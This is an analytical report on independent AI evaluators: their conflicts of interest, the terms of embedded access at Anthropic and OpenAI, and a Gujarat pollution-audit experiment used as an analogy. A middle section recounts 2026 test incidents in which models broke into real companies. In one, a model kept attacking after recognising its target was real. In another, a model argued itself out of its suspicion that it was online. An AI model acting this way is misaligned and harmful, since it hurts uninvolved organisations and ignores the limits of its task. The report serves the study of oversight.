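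Accenture's income from helping clients use Claude gives it a reason to avoid damaging Claude's reputation, even if its evaluation fee is fixed. As an example with invented figures, suppose Accenture earns $10 million a year from evaluating Claude and $200 million a year from this consulting. If a damning report would reduce the consulting income by 5%, publishing it would cost Accenture $10 million a year, as much as it earns from the evaluations. A clause forbidding payment by result would not prevent this loss.

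Accenture also has reasons to be careful. Its clients would blame it if a model it had both sold and evaluated caused them serious harm. It also doesn't depend on Anthropic alone, since it had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). But the OpenAI partnership also gives it a commercial interest in another company it might evaluate. A strict separation between Faculty and the consultants who sell Claude would help, though neither company appears to have described one.

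### What METR can see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement with METR on 15 October. METR's six evaluators have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. METR uses its own funding.

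Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Excluding architecture could matter for safety, because a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. An evaluator asked whether chain-of-thought monitoring still works would want to know about such a change.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and colleagues, proposes a similar arrangement.

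Most evaluators won't get these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge.
- In the third, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

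METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Some secrecy is easy to defend here, because a detailed account of how a model could help make a weapon might help someone make one. But a right of approval covers the whole report, including criticism that contains nothing dangerous. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

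### The dispute over publication

Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings could leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Another said the problem was hard to settle because the information a company most wants to protect can also show how risky a model is.

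Anthropic had broad rights to cut material from two reports that METR published on 5 November. It cut most of the key evidence from one of them, the acceleration study. The other, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but it was still able to publish the unwelcome conclusion that those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

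It isn't clear that the embedded team's terms would have left more of the acceleration study public. According to UA.News, Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. If that list is complete, METR could publish data on staffing or computing. But Anthropic's October announcement names computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material it can't share publicly. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the November cuts were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and much of what an embedded team learns could fit that description.

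*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a reason for the public to see the evidence behind an evaluator's verdict, even when the evaluator is competent and honest. Research on how humans might lose control of AI is at an early stage, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Developers also rarely make standard claims that an evaluator could simply confirm or reject. Two careful evaluators might therefore read the same evidence differently, and other researchers can't help settle the disagreement or develop better standards without seeing that evidence.

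### How the arrangements compare with the open letter

On 18 September, the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a 2024 Nobel laureate in physics, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Staff of METR, SecureBio and the AI evaluator Transluce also signed in a personal capacity. These organisations know the practical problems well, and would benefit from the access and secure funding that the letter calls for.

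The table splits the letter's five conditions into smaller parts. "Undisclosed" means that the public accounts of the deals described above don't show whether a part is met.

| Condition | Accenture | METR |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No other significant business with the developer | Not met: large consulting partnership | Apparently met, though METR receives free use of models |
| 1. No pay that depends on findings | Undisclosed; Anthropic pays | Met: no pay from Anthropic |
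| 1. Full editorial control | Undisclosed; publication rights more limited than METR's | Largely met: no veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 2. Several evaluators, free to report disagreements | Several evaluators; right to report disagreements undisclosed | Several evaluators; METR can publish its own conclusions |
| 3. Openness about methods, access and terms | Undisclosed | Largely met: METR can describe its access and limits, and dispute cuts |
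| 3. Direct contact with the board | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| 4. Protection from retaliation | Undisclosed | Funding doesn't come from Anthropic; legal protection and security of access undisclosed |
| 5. Access like that of highly privileged employees | Promised in September; more limited in October | Largely met, but model architecture is off limits |

Accenture clearly fails the condition on other business because of its consulting partnership with Anthropic, which would remain even if Anthropic met the letter's other conditions. METR comes much closer, but the gaps in its column are important. The letter's only exception to access is for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, which wouldn't cover a model's architecture. The letter also asks for a time limit on the redaction process, but the accounts of METR's terms don't mention one. Without a limit, a dispute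 over a few paragraphs could delay a report until the model is already in use.

### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessments on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
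| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against human control, and whether anyone could detect it | Four months, six staff | Only agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Not given | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | No publication of results about internal-only models |
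| Goodfire | Models' inner workings during training | Not given | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how detailed these agreements have to be. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but agreed not to withhold it merely because it was unfavourable. Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has selected.

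Apollo also can't publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it weakens one of the main advantages of working inside the company. If an employee tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety check and left no record, OpenAI can decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish what the employee said.

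Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilots don't fulfil Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't access OpenAI's internal Slack, and no evaluator checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the terms as a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had asked colleagues why evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more.

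OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still widen access. It has agreed to let METR set its own priorities within the chosen training run, and has tentatively agreed to a second METR project on monitoring. It also plans a follow-up of about eight weeks with Transluce in early 2027, on how test results affect decisions to release a model. That would bring an outsider closer to those decisions, which the 2026 pilots mostly don't cover.

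### The case for embedding evaluators

An embedded evaluator can learn things that nobody would think to send to an outsider. For example, before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, an evaluator in the same office as the expert testers could have heard their doubts, asked about the reasons and run more tests.

Embedding also separates testing from the launch schedule. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, while its team at OpenAI has four months. A longer stay lets evaluators follow up odd results, compare successive checkpoints and find out whether a problem began during training. They can also examine models that only the developer's staff use. A review just before a public launch could not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved agents that OpenAI was running internally.

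Outside evaluators also have to trust the developer's selection of evidence. The survey that METR criticised in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is a small example. An embedded team could read the original answers, ask why the sample was so small and interview other employees. If staff answered candidly, the team might find that the survey was misleading, or that Anthropic's conclusion was right despite the weak evidence.

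### The case against

METR's team of six can't examine everything a large developer does. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that the team will spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, test results and incident reports. He supports the arrangement but considers it a pilot. Even a team with access to everything has to choose what to read, and may rely on the developer's staff to point out what matters.

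Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks. Krell argues that the comparison works against the company, since large banks have teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established practice. Bank examiners also have a different kind of authority, because they work for the state and the bank can't replace or dismiss them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by the company's invitation.

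Embedding worsens the problem of evaluators depending on developers for access. An embedded evaluator that offends the developer could lose its office, its colleagues' cooperation and months of accumulated knowledge, as well as access to the next model. METR has admitted that, even before any of its staff worked inside Anthropic, its need for good relations made it slower to object to redactions.

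Working closely with a company can influence evaluators even if nobody threatens them. Embedded evaluators eat lunch with the people whose work they judge, learn the company's vocabulary and come to understand why each shortcut seemed reasonable. They may come to see a missed safety check that would alarm an outsider as an ordinary delay. Some may also hope to work for the company later. This process, known as capture, is hard to detect because captured evaluators can sincerely believe they are being fair. Nobody has yet measured it among embedded AI evaluators, and the arrangements are too new to have much of a record.

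Some critics think METR was already too close to Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Others compare private evaluators to accountants with conflicts of interest and want state regulation instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

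A developer can also steer an evaluation by choosing the questions. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack. An accurate report on one training run could reassure readers even if the most serious problems lie elsewhere. At Anthropic, this risk is greatest in the first tier, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. METR has wide access there, which gives it a much better chance of finding its own questions.

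Finally, a developer might cite its embedded evaluators as a reason to accept less scrutiny from others. The letter's signatories want embedding to add to other oversight. There is some reason for concern, because ITPro has reported that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, which would be the first time the institute was left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. Anthropic may have had reasons unrelated to embedding, but evaluators who work in a developer's offices at its invitation cannot easily replace a government institute.

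### What the remedies would cost

Regular rotation limits capture by replacing evaluators before they become too attached to the company, but the team loses knowledge each time someone leaves. Suppose each new member of a six-person team needs two months to learn a developer's systems. With one-year terms, the team spends 12 of its 72 working months each year on this learning, or about 17%. Two-year terms reduce that to about 8% but give each person twice as long to become attached. Staggering the changes would keep some experienced people on the team.

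Rotating evaluators also requires replacements, and METR already struggles to hire. Moving people between developers would make good use of scarce experts, but Anthropic is unlikely to welcome someone who has just spent a year learning OpenAI's secrets, or to want its own secrets taken to OpenAI. Evaluators may have to do other research between postings, so the organisation would need more staff than it has postings to fill.

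Cooling-off periods reduce the incentive for an evaluator's staff to favor a developer that might later hire them. OpenAI's protocols include them, along with disclosure of conflicts. Staff who can't join the developer for a year after leaving the evaluation team have less to gain from writing a favorable report. But the rule asks people to give up a well-paid option, and some good candidates may refuse the posting unless their employer pays them more. A rule for people moving from developers to evaluators keeps out those who know the systems best. A narrower version could let them start at once but bar them from judging their former team's work.

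A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or punish evaluators for work done in good faith. The letter asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that evaluators can count on after an unflattering report. The developer gives up some of its power to deter leaks, so the agreement has to distinguish good-faith findings from careless disclosure of secrets. It also has to address quieter forms of retaliation, since Anthropic could keep a promise never to sue METR and still end the arrangement. A guaranteed minimum term would prevent that, but could leave the developer with an evaluator that does poor work.

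A ban on pay that depends on findings is easy to adopt, since the parties only have to agree on a fixed fee. But it would change less here than the other remedies, because METR takes no fee and Accenture's larger interest is in its consulting business. To meet the letter's condition on other business, Accenture would have to give up its partnership with Anthropic, or Anthropic would have to find another evaluator.

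## Test environments that reached real companies: the incidents of 2026

An evaluator can harm people who have nothing to do with the model it is testing. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests that should have run only in a simulation. All four developers were working with Irregular, the Tel Aviv company that also tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. A fault in Irregular's test environment had left the models connected to the internet.

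### What the developers disclosed

Anthropic was the first to find the problem, in a review of its own tests that it began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the earliest from April, Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Irregular operated the test environment, and Anthropic supplied the instructions, which told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies.

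The most serious harm was to a company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and then went further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

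Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that the same thing had happened with OpenAI's models. In a statement on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) said Irregular had been running the test and that a model had broken into one real website. Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

OpenAI's statement also covered an incident at UK AISI that did not involve Irregular. AISI had given models internet access to make a test more realistic, but had not told them explicitly how they could use it. AISI counted 19 events outside the permitted scope, two of them by an OpenAI model. Its security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, three days after the test began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

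Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company, which it did not name. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited an unnamed source who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the company's internal systems. A Meta spokesperson attributed the incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Meta promised a full retrospective but did not explain in its first statements who had noticed the break-in or when.

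Google said nothing publicly until 18 September, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) confirms that Irregular conducted the test, and quotes Google as saying it had made sure the three companies knew. According to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*, Google had kept quiet because it thought its safety measures had worked, since Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. Stopping counts in the model's favour, but Gemini had already entered the companies' systems by then.

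The developers' figures add up to eight organisations. The true number may be lower, because Irregular says that models from several customers attacked the same web address.

### Irregular's account

By 7 August three developers had named Irregular. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company declined to say whether any other client was affected. Irregular has since said that it told all the relevant developers in late July, so it already knew about Google.

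Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in mid-August, traces the problem to one scenario in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data from a fictional company. Irregular's engineers had checked the invented name against existing companies but missed a little-known website that used it. Most runs stayed inside the simulation. Incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot.

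Irregular argues that the disclosures all concern one underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Anthropic's disclosure supports Woodward, because its three incidents involved different fictional scenarios. The unlucky choice of name explains only one of them. Open internet access could explain all three, but that would mean the fault extended beyond a single scenario.

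Irregular said it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", although later in the post it referred to only "some of the relevant parties". Google had not yet commented. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, but readers could reasonably have concluded that the list of affected developers was complete.

In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said the fix was straightforward and took less than a day. The first break-ins happened in April, but nobody noticed them until late July.

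Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that one badly configured environment is a supplier-management problem, whereas four independent failures would reveal more about the models. The shared supplier is still a concern, because when a few evaluators serve most of the leading developers, one evaluator's mistake can affect them all. Because the labs shared a supplier, Anthropic's review also exposed the problem at the other three.

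### Who answered for the harm

Anthropic said it was working to repair the damage with the two organisations it had reached. None of the companies mentioned compensation, an insurance claim or the terms of the testing contracts in their statements. Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether law enforcement had contacted them and whether any victim was considering legal action, and none of the four answered. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google notified authorities but doesn't identify them.

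There is also no public sign that Irregular lost a customer. OpenAI and Anthropic said they looked forward to working with it further, and its results appeared in GPT-6 Astra's system card in September. Loss of business is a weak penalty in this market because few companies can do this kind of testing, and a developer that dropped Irregular might struggle to replace it.

Some of the political pressure fell on the developers. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) acknowledged that Meta's evaluator had made the configuration error, but still questioned Meta's own containment and monitoring, and how the company authorised tests with reduced safeguards.

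### The legal positions

The general principles are fairly clear, but the details vary between countries, and outsiders can't predict how a particular claim would end without seeing the contracts.

Irregular's duty to a developer comes mainly from their contract. A contractor must normally work with reasonable skill and care and supply what it promised. If Irregular promised an isolated environment, a developer could claim the cost of investigating the incident and repeating the tests, up to any limit in the contract. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that testing contracts usually cover such things as targets, excluded systems and when to stop, and assume that the environment works as both sides believe. It argues that a client should be able to find out months later whether its tests used a faulty configuration.

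The victims had no contract with anyone involved, but they could sue for negligence. They would have to show that a company owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused their loss. They would not have to prove that the evaluator had missed a danger in the model, because the test itself did the damage. But many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the cost of cleaning up after a break-in may count as one. A defendant could also blame the victim's poor security, and Irregular says the affected website lacked several common protections. Poor security might reduce the compensation, but it wouldn't make the break-in lawful.

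Criminal liability for computer misuse usually depends on what a person knew or intended. If staff believed that a model was attacking a simulation, prosecutors would find it hard to show that the staff intended to enter a real system.

A developer is responsible for its own carelessness. In common-law countries, a client is generally not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but it may be liable if it kept control of the part of the work that went wrong, or if the activity was unusually dangerous. A victim could argue that running a skilled hacking model without its normal safeguards is unusually dangerous.

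Contracts also affect who ultimately pays. Suppose, with invented figures, that a victim wins $2 million from a developer and the contract caps Irregular's liability to the developer at $500,000. The developer would bear the remaining $1.5 million even if Irregular caused the entire loss. A low cap gives the developer more reason to supervise and the evaluator less reason to be careful. Without a cap, one incident could ruin a company of Irregular's size, which The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* puts at about 45 employees. Lawmakers who offer evaluators legal immunity need to decide whether it covers this kind of harm.

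### Contractor's error or developer's failure to supervise

Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Its disclosures are detailed enough to describe each company's role.

| What went wrong | Irregular's part | Anthropic's part |
|---|---|---|
| Models could reach the internet | Operated an environment without the intended isolation | Did not check the connections carefully enough before the tests |
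| A fictional target had a real company's name | Chose the name and missed the match | None disclosed |
| The instructions were misleading | Shared in the misunderstanding about internet access | Told models they had no access, and set no limits on where they could search |
| Nobody noticed for months | Did not find the activity in its logs | Generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests |
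| Models attacked real systems | None beyond the setup | Trained the models and supplied them without their usual filters |

Blame for the misunderstanding over internet access is the hardest to assign. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures for tests that typically had internet access. The mistake was in Anthropic's instructions if Irregular normally ran this test online and had told Anthropic so, but in Irregular's setup if Anthropic had asked for an isolated test. Their correspondence might settle this, but it isn't public.

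Time pressure is another shared cause. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete its evaluations. It doesn't say who sets that limit, but developers decide when outsiders receive a model and when to launch it. A developer that leaves its evaluator too little time to check the environment shares responsibility for what the evaluator misses.

The models' own behaviour also contributed. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise. The research model eventually stopped. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August it blamed both operational security and two alignment problems, which *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in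 pursuit of a narrow task. The later explanation puts more of the responsibility on Anthropic, because Irregular had no part in training the models.

Checking a sample of transcripts was unlikely to expose such rare events. If a developer reviews a random 1% of runs, the chance of including at least one of the six bad ones is 1 − 0.99^6, or about 6%. Reviewing 10% raises it to 47%. Anthropic's post does not give the share of runs the company reviewed. Monitoring every run avoids the sampling problem, but a hacking test consists largely of activity that would look suspicious anywhere else. Irregular says most existing tools also flag legitimate test activity, so reviewers have to find the real problems among many false alarms.

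### New checks and their effect on outside testing

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. By 31 August it had resumed external ones, so that pause lasted 39 days at most. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- Block internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape the environment under close supervision before the real test.
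- Confirm that the task can be solved, because models often look for other routes when it can't.
- State limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end any run that goes beyond its scope.

Stating limits as instructions addresses a weakness in the original tests. A model told that it has no internet access has reason to treat a real website as fake, whereas an instruction to stay offline still applies if the isolation fails. In AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra, a more explicit ban on internet access nearly eliminated unauthorised attacks.

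OpenAI promised to review how it approves internet access and weaker safeguards in outside tests, and how evaluators should report incidents. Irregular said it would agree on each test's setup more clearly with customers, check names again before each run and expand manual review. It also plans a white paper on safe testing.

The industry has not settled whether these tests should be online. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported in August that developers and security firms were reconsidering their methods. Lahav and AISI favour controlled internet access for some tests, because real attackers use the internet and an isolated test may underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic still allows such access, but first works with the evaluator to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its scope.

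None of the developers' statements gives the number of outside tests before and after the incidents, so the effect on the amount of testing is unknown. The new checks reduce the time available for testing unless the developer extends the deadline. One day of checks would take up a third of a 72-hour evaluation and half of a 48-hour one. Small evaluators may also struggle to pay for secure environments and live monitoring. A developer could host the tests for them, but it would then control the environment in which outsiders judge its model.

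## The Gujarat experiment: changing who pays auditors

Economists studying pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat compared the same auditors under two ways of choosing and paying them, a comparison that none of the AI cases so far offers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The experiment covered 473 industrial plants, about half of which got auditors they had neither chosen nor paid.

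### The ordinary system

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because the regulator's own inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, a plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire an audit firm. The firm's staff visited three times, for about a day each, took air and water samples, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing a false report could lose its certificate.

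Plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They reported paying an average of about $480 per audit, but proper sampling and laboratory work cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200. At these prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. The Board considered the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them.

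To find out how inaccurate the auditors' reports were, the researchers hired engineering colleges to repeat the measurements at some of the audited plants. The clearest results are for particles in boiler smoke, which the law limits to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, but only 19% were in that range when the colleges repeated the measurements. Auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, while the colleges found that 59% were.

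Auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the back-check readings did not. If plants had cleaned up only as much as the law required, or if the regulator had chosen a limit that most plants already met, both sets of readings would have clustered there. Auditors also missed some very clean plants, perhaps because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring. Across all pollutants, auditors' readings were within the legal limit 29 percentage points more often than back-check readings were.

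### What the experiment changed

The researchers left 240 plants in the ordinary system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one. The new system had four elements:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers invited all certified audit firms of the relevant class to take part, and assigned plants at random to those that volunteered. A plant could not replace its auditor.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 per plant from a pool of money raised for the study. This covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
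- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year only, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, so the average stayed at $900.

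To score accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

(auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the back-check readings

The standard deviation measures how much readings vary between plants, and dividing by it puts different pollutants on one scale. If an auditor reported 140, the back-check found 200 and the standard deviation was 100, the score would be −0.6. The researchers averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results.

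A 20% chance of a back-check can strongly deter an auditor who has many plants. If each visit has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents figures on ten visits has only an 11% chance (0.8^10) of avoiding back-checks on all ten.

### Effects on reports and on pollution

The researchers measured honesty by running back-checks in both groups at the end of the second year. They measured pollution in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

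| Outcome | Ordinary system | Change under the new system | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess of "legal" readings in audits over back-checks | 29 points | −23 points | −31 to −16 |
| Excess of readings just under the limit | 27 points | −19 points | −25 to −12 |
| Average audit reading minus back-check, in standard deviations | −0.30 | +0.21 | +0.07 to +0.35 |
| Pollution in the final survey, in standard deviations | 0.08 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.02 |
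| Share of readings within the limit in the final survey | 57% | +3 points | −3 to +8 |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% but did not disappear. Auditors in the new system still reported 39% of the smoke readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems. Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come from better firms joining the experiment.

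Around 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, and these may have been unusually dirty. When the researchers adjusted for the kinds of plants that were missing, the fall in false compliance was still 19 points and clearly different from zero. The improvement in average readings shrank to 0.17 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range that includes zero, so the evidence for it is weaker.

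The fall in pollution is less certain. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group contributed to it, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. The researchers cite those plants' long records of violations as evidence that the extreme readings were real. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and could be zero. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by a research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28% fall in "air and water pollutants" without separating the two.

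The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution the most, probably because of how the Board punished violations. It threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found readings above ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore risked little from an honest audit, which may be why the share of readings within the limit hardly rose.

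The new system cost an estimated $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control, and produced about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. Duflo and colleagues call these figures far from definitive.

### Which element made the difference

The experiment tested the four elements as a package, and there were too few plants to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some would work alone. Auditors who are paid more but not checked can keep the extra money, or return some of it to the plant in exchange for future business. If auditors are back-checked but not randomly assigned, plants still have a reason to prefer lenient ones. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

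The timing of the accuracy pay gives some evidence of its effect. Auditors in the new system reported higher pollution from the start of the first year, so the other three elements had an effect without it. Their readings then gradually fell, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary group, with a 95% range of 0.08 to 0.44.

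This is weaker evidence than the main results because every auditor in the new system got accuracy pay at the same time, and something else may also have changed that January. The researchers had also scored each auditor's first-year readings to demonstrate the formula, and seeing that score might have made auditors more careful even without a bonus.

The evidence on back-checks is more tentative. Auditors in the ordinary system did not expect any, but some learned of them when the colleges visited their plants at the end of the second year. Those auditors then reported more accurately at other plants in the ordinary system, although their pay had not changed. In the new system, where auditors already expected checks, a recent visit did not affect accuracy.

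Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the more honest reporting. Firms working in both systems had the extra income whichever plant they were auditing, yet they reported more honestly only under the new system. The average fee under the new system was also about $420 higher, but visiting the plant and measuring properly cost about $520 more than inventing the figures. Many auditors would have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent figures, so the risk of losing future work probably mattered too.

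### The statewide reform

Gujarat adopted part of the new system across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors to plants at random, and neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice. Plants pay a fixed price for the audit. J-PAL does not mention back-checks or accuracy pay in describing the statewide rules, and it reports no measurement of the rules' effect. The experiment's two-year results may not hold under these rules, especially if auditors no longer expect anyone to repeat their readings. The original researchers also warned that, even with back-checks, auditors and checkers might eventually collude.

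Guidance for federal and regional environmental regulators elsewhere cites the study as an example of effective independent verification, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a summary by the study's funder, 3ie.

### Which parts could work for AI evaluators

The experiment undermines a common view of when a company can safely choose its own evaluator. According to *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), this is acceptable only if the risks are well understood and the testing procedure is standardized. Gujarat's pollution audits came close to meeting both conditions, yet auditors still invented figures. Standard tests make cheating easier to detect, but only when someone checks for it.

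Some AI tests would be easier to check than factory emissions were in Gujarat, because a saved checkpoint stays the same, while a factory's smoke can change in ten days. A second evaluator could rerun an automated set of questions on the checkpoint, with the same settings and safeguards, and soon discover invented scores.

Most of the important judgements in AI evaluation are harder to check than smoke measurements. Two colleges measuring the same smoke with the same equipment should get similar numbers, but two honest evaluators can get very different results from the same model if one is better at eliciting its abilities or words the instructions differently, as UK AISI found with GPT-6 Astra. A disagreement between evaluators might therefore reflect skill or a small difference in method rather than dishonesty. A second round of expert probing also costs about as much as the first.

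Paying for accuracy could do harm in these cases. If an evaluator found that a model can help with a cyberattack and a less skilled back-checker failed to reproduce the result, the evaluator would lose money under Gujarat's formula despite being right. Evaluators might respond by using familiar methods and reporting what they expect the back-checker to find. Having the back-checker replay the original transcripts and tools before trying anything new would reduce this risk. It would confirm a real discovery, but it would not reveal a danger that both evaluators had missed.

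Random back-checks also put less pressure on an evaluator that does few evaluations. METR lists 15 model evaluations over three and a half years, or about four a year. If each had a 20% chance of being back-checked, METR would have a 41% chance of going a year without a back-check. A funder would need to check a much larger share to create the same pressure as in Gujarat.

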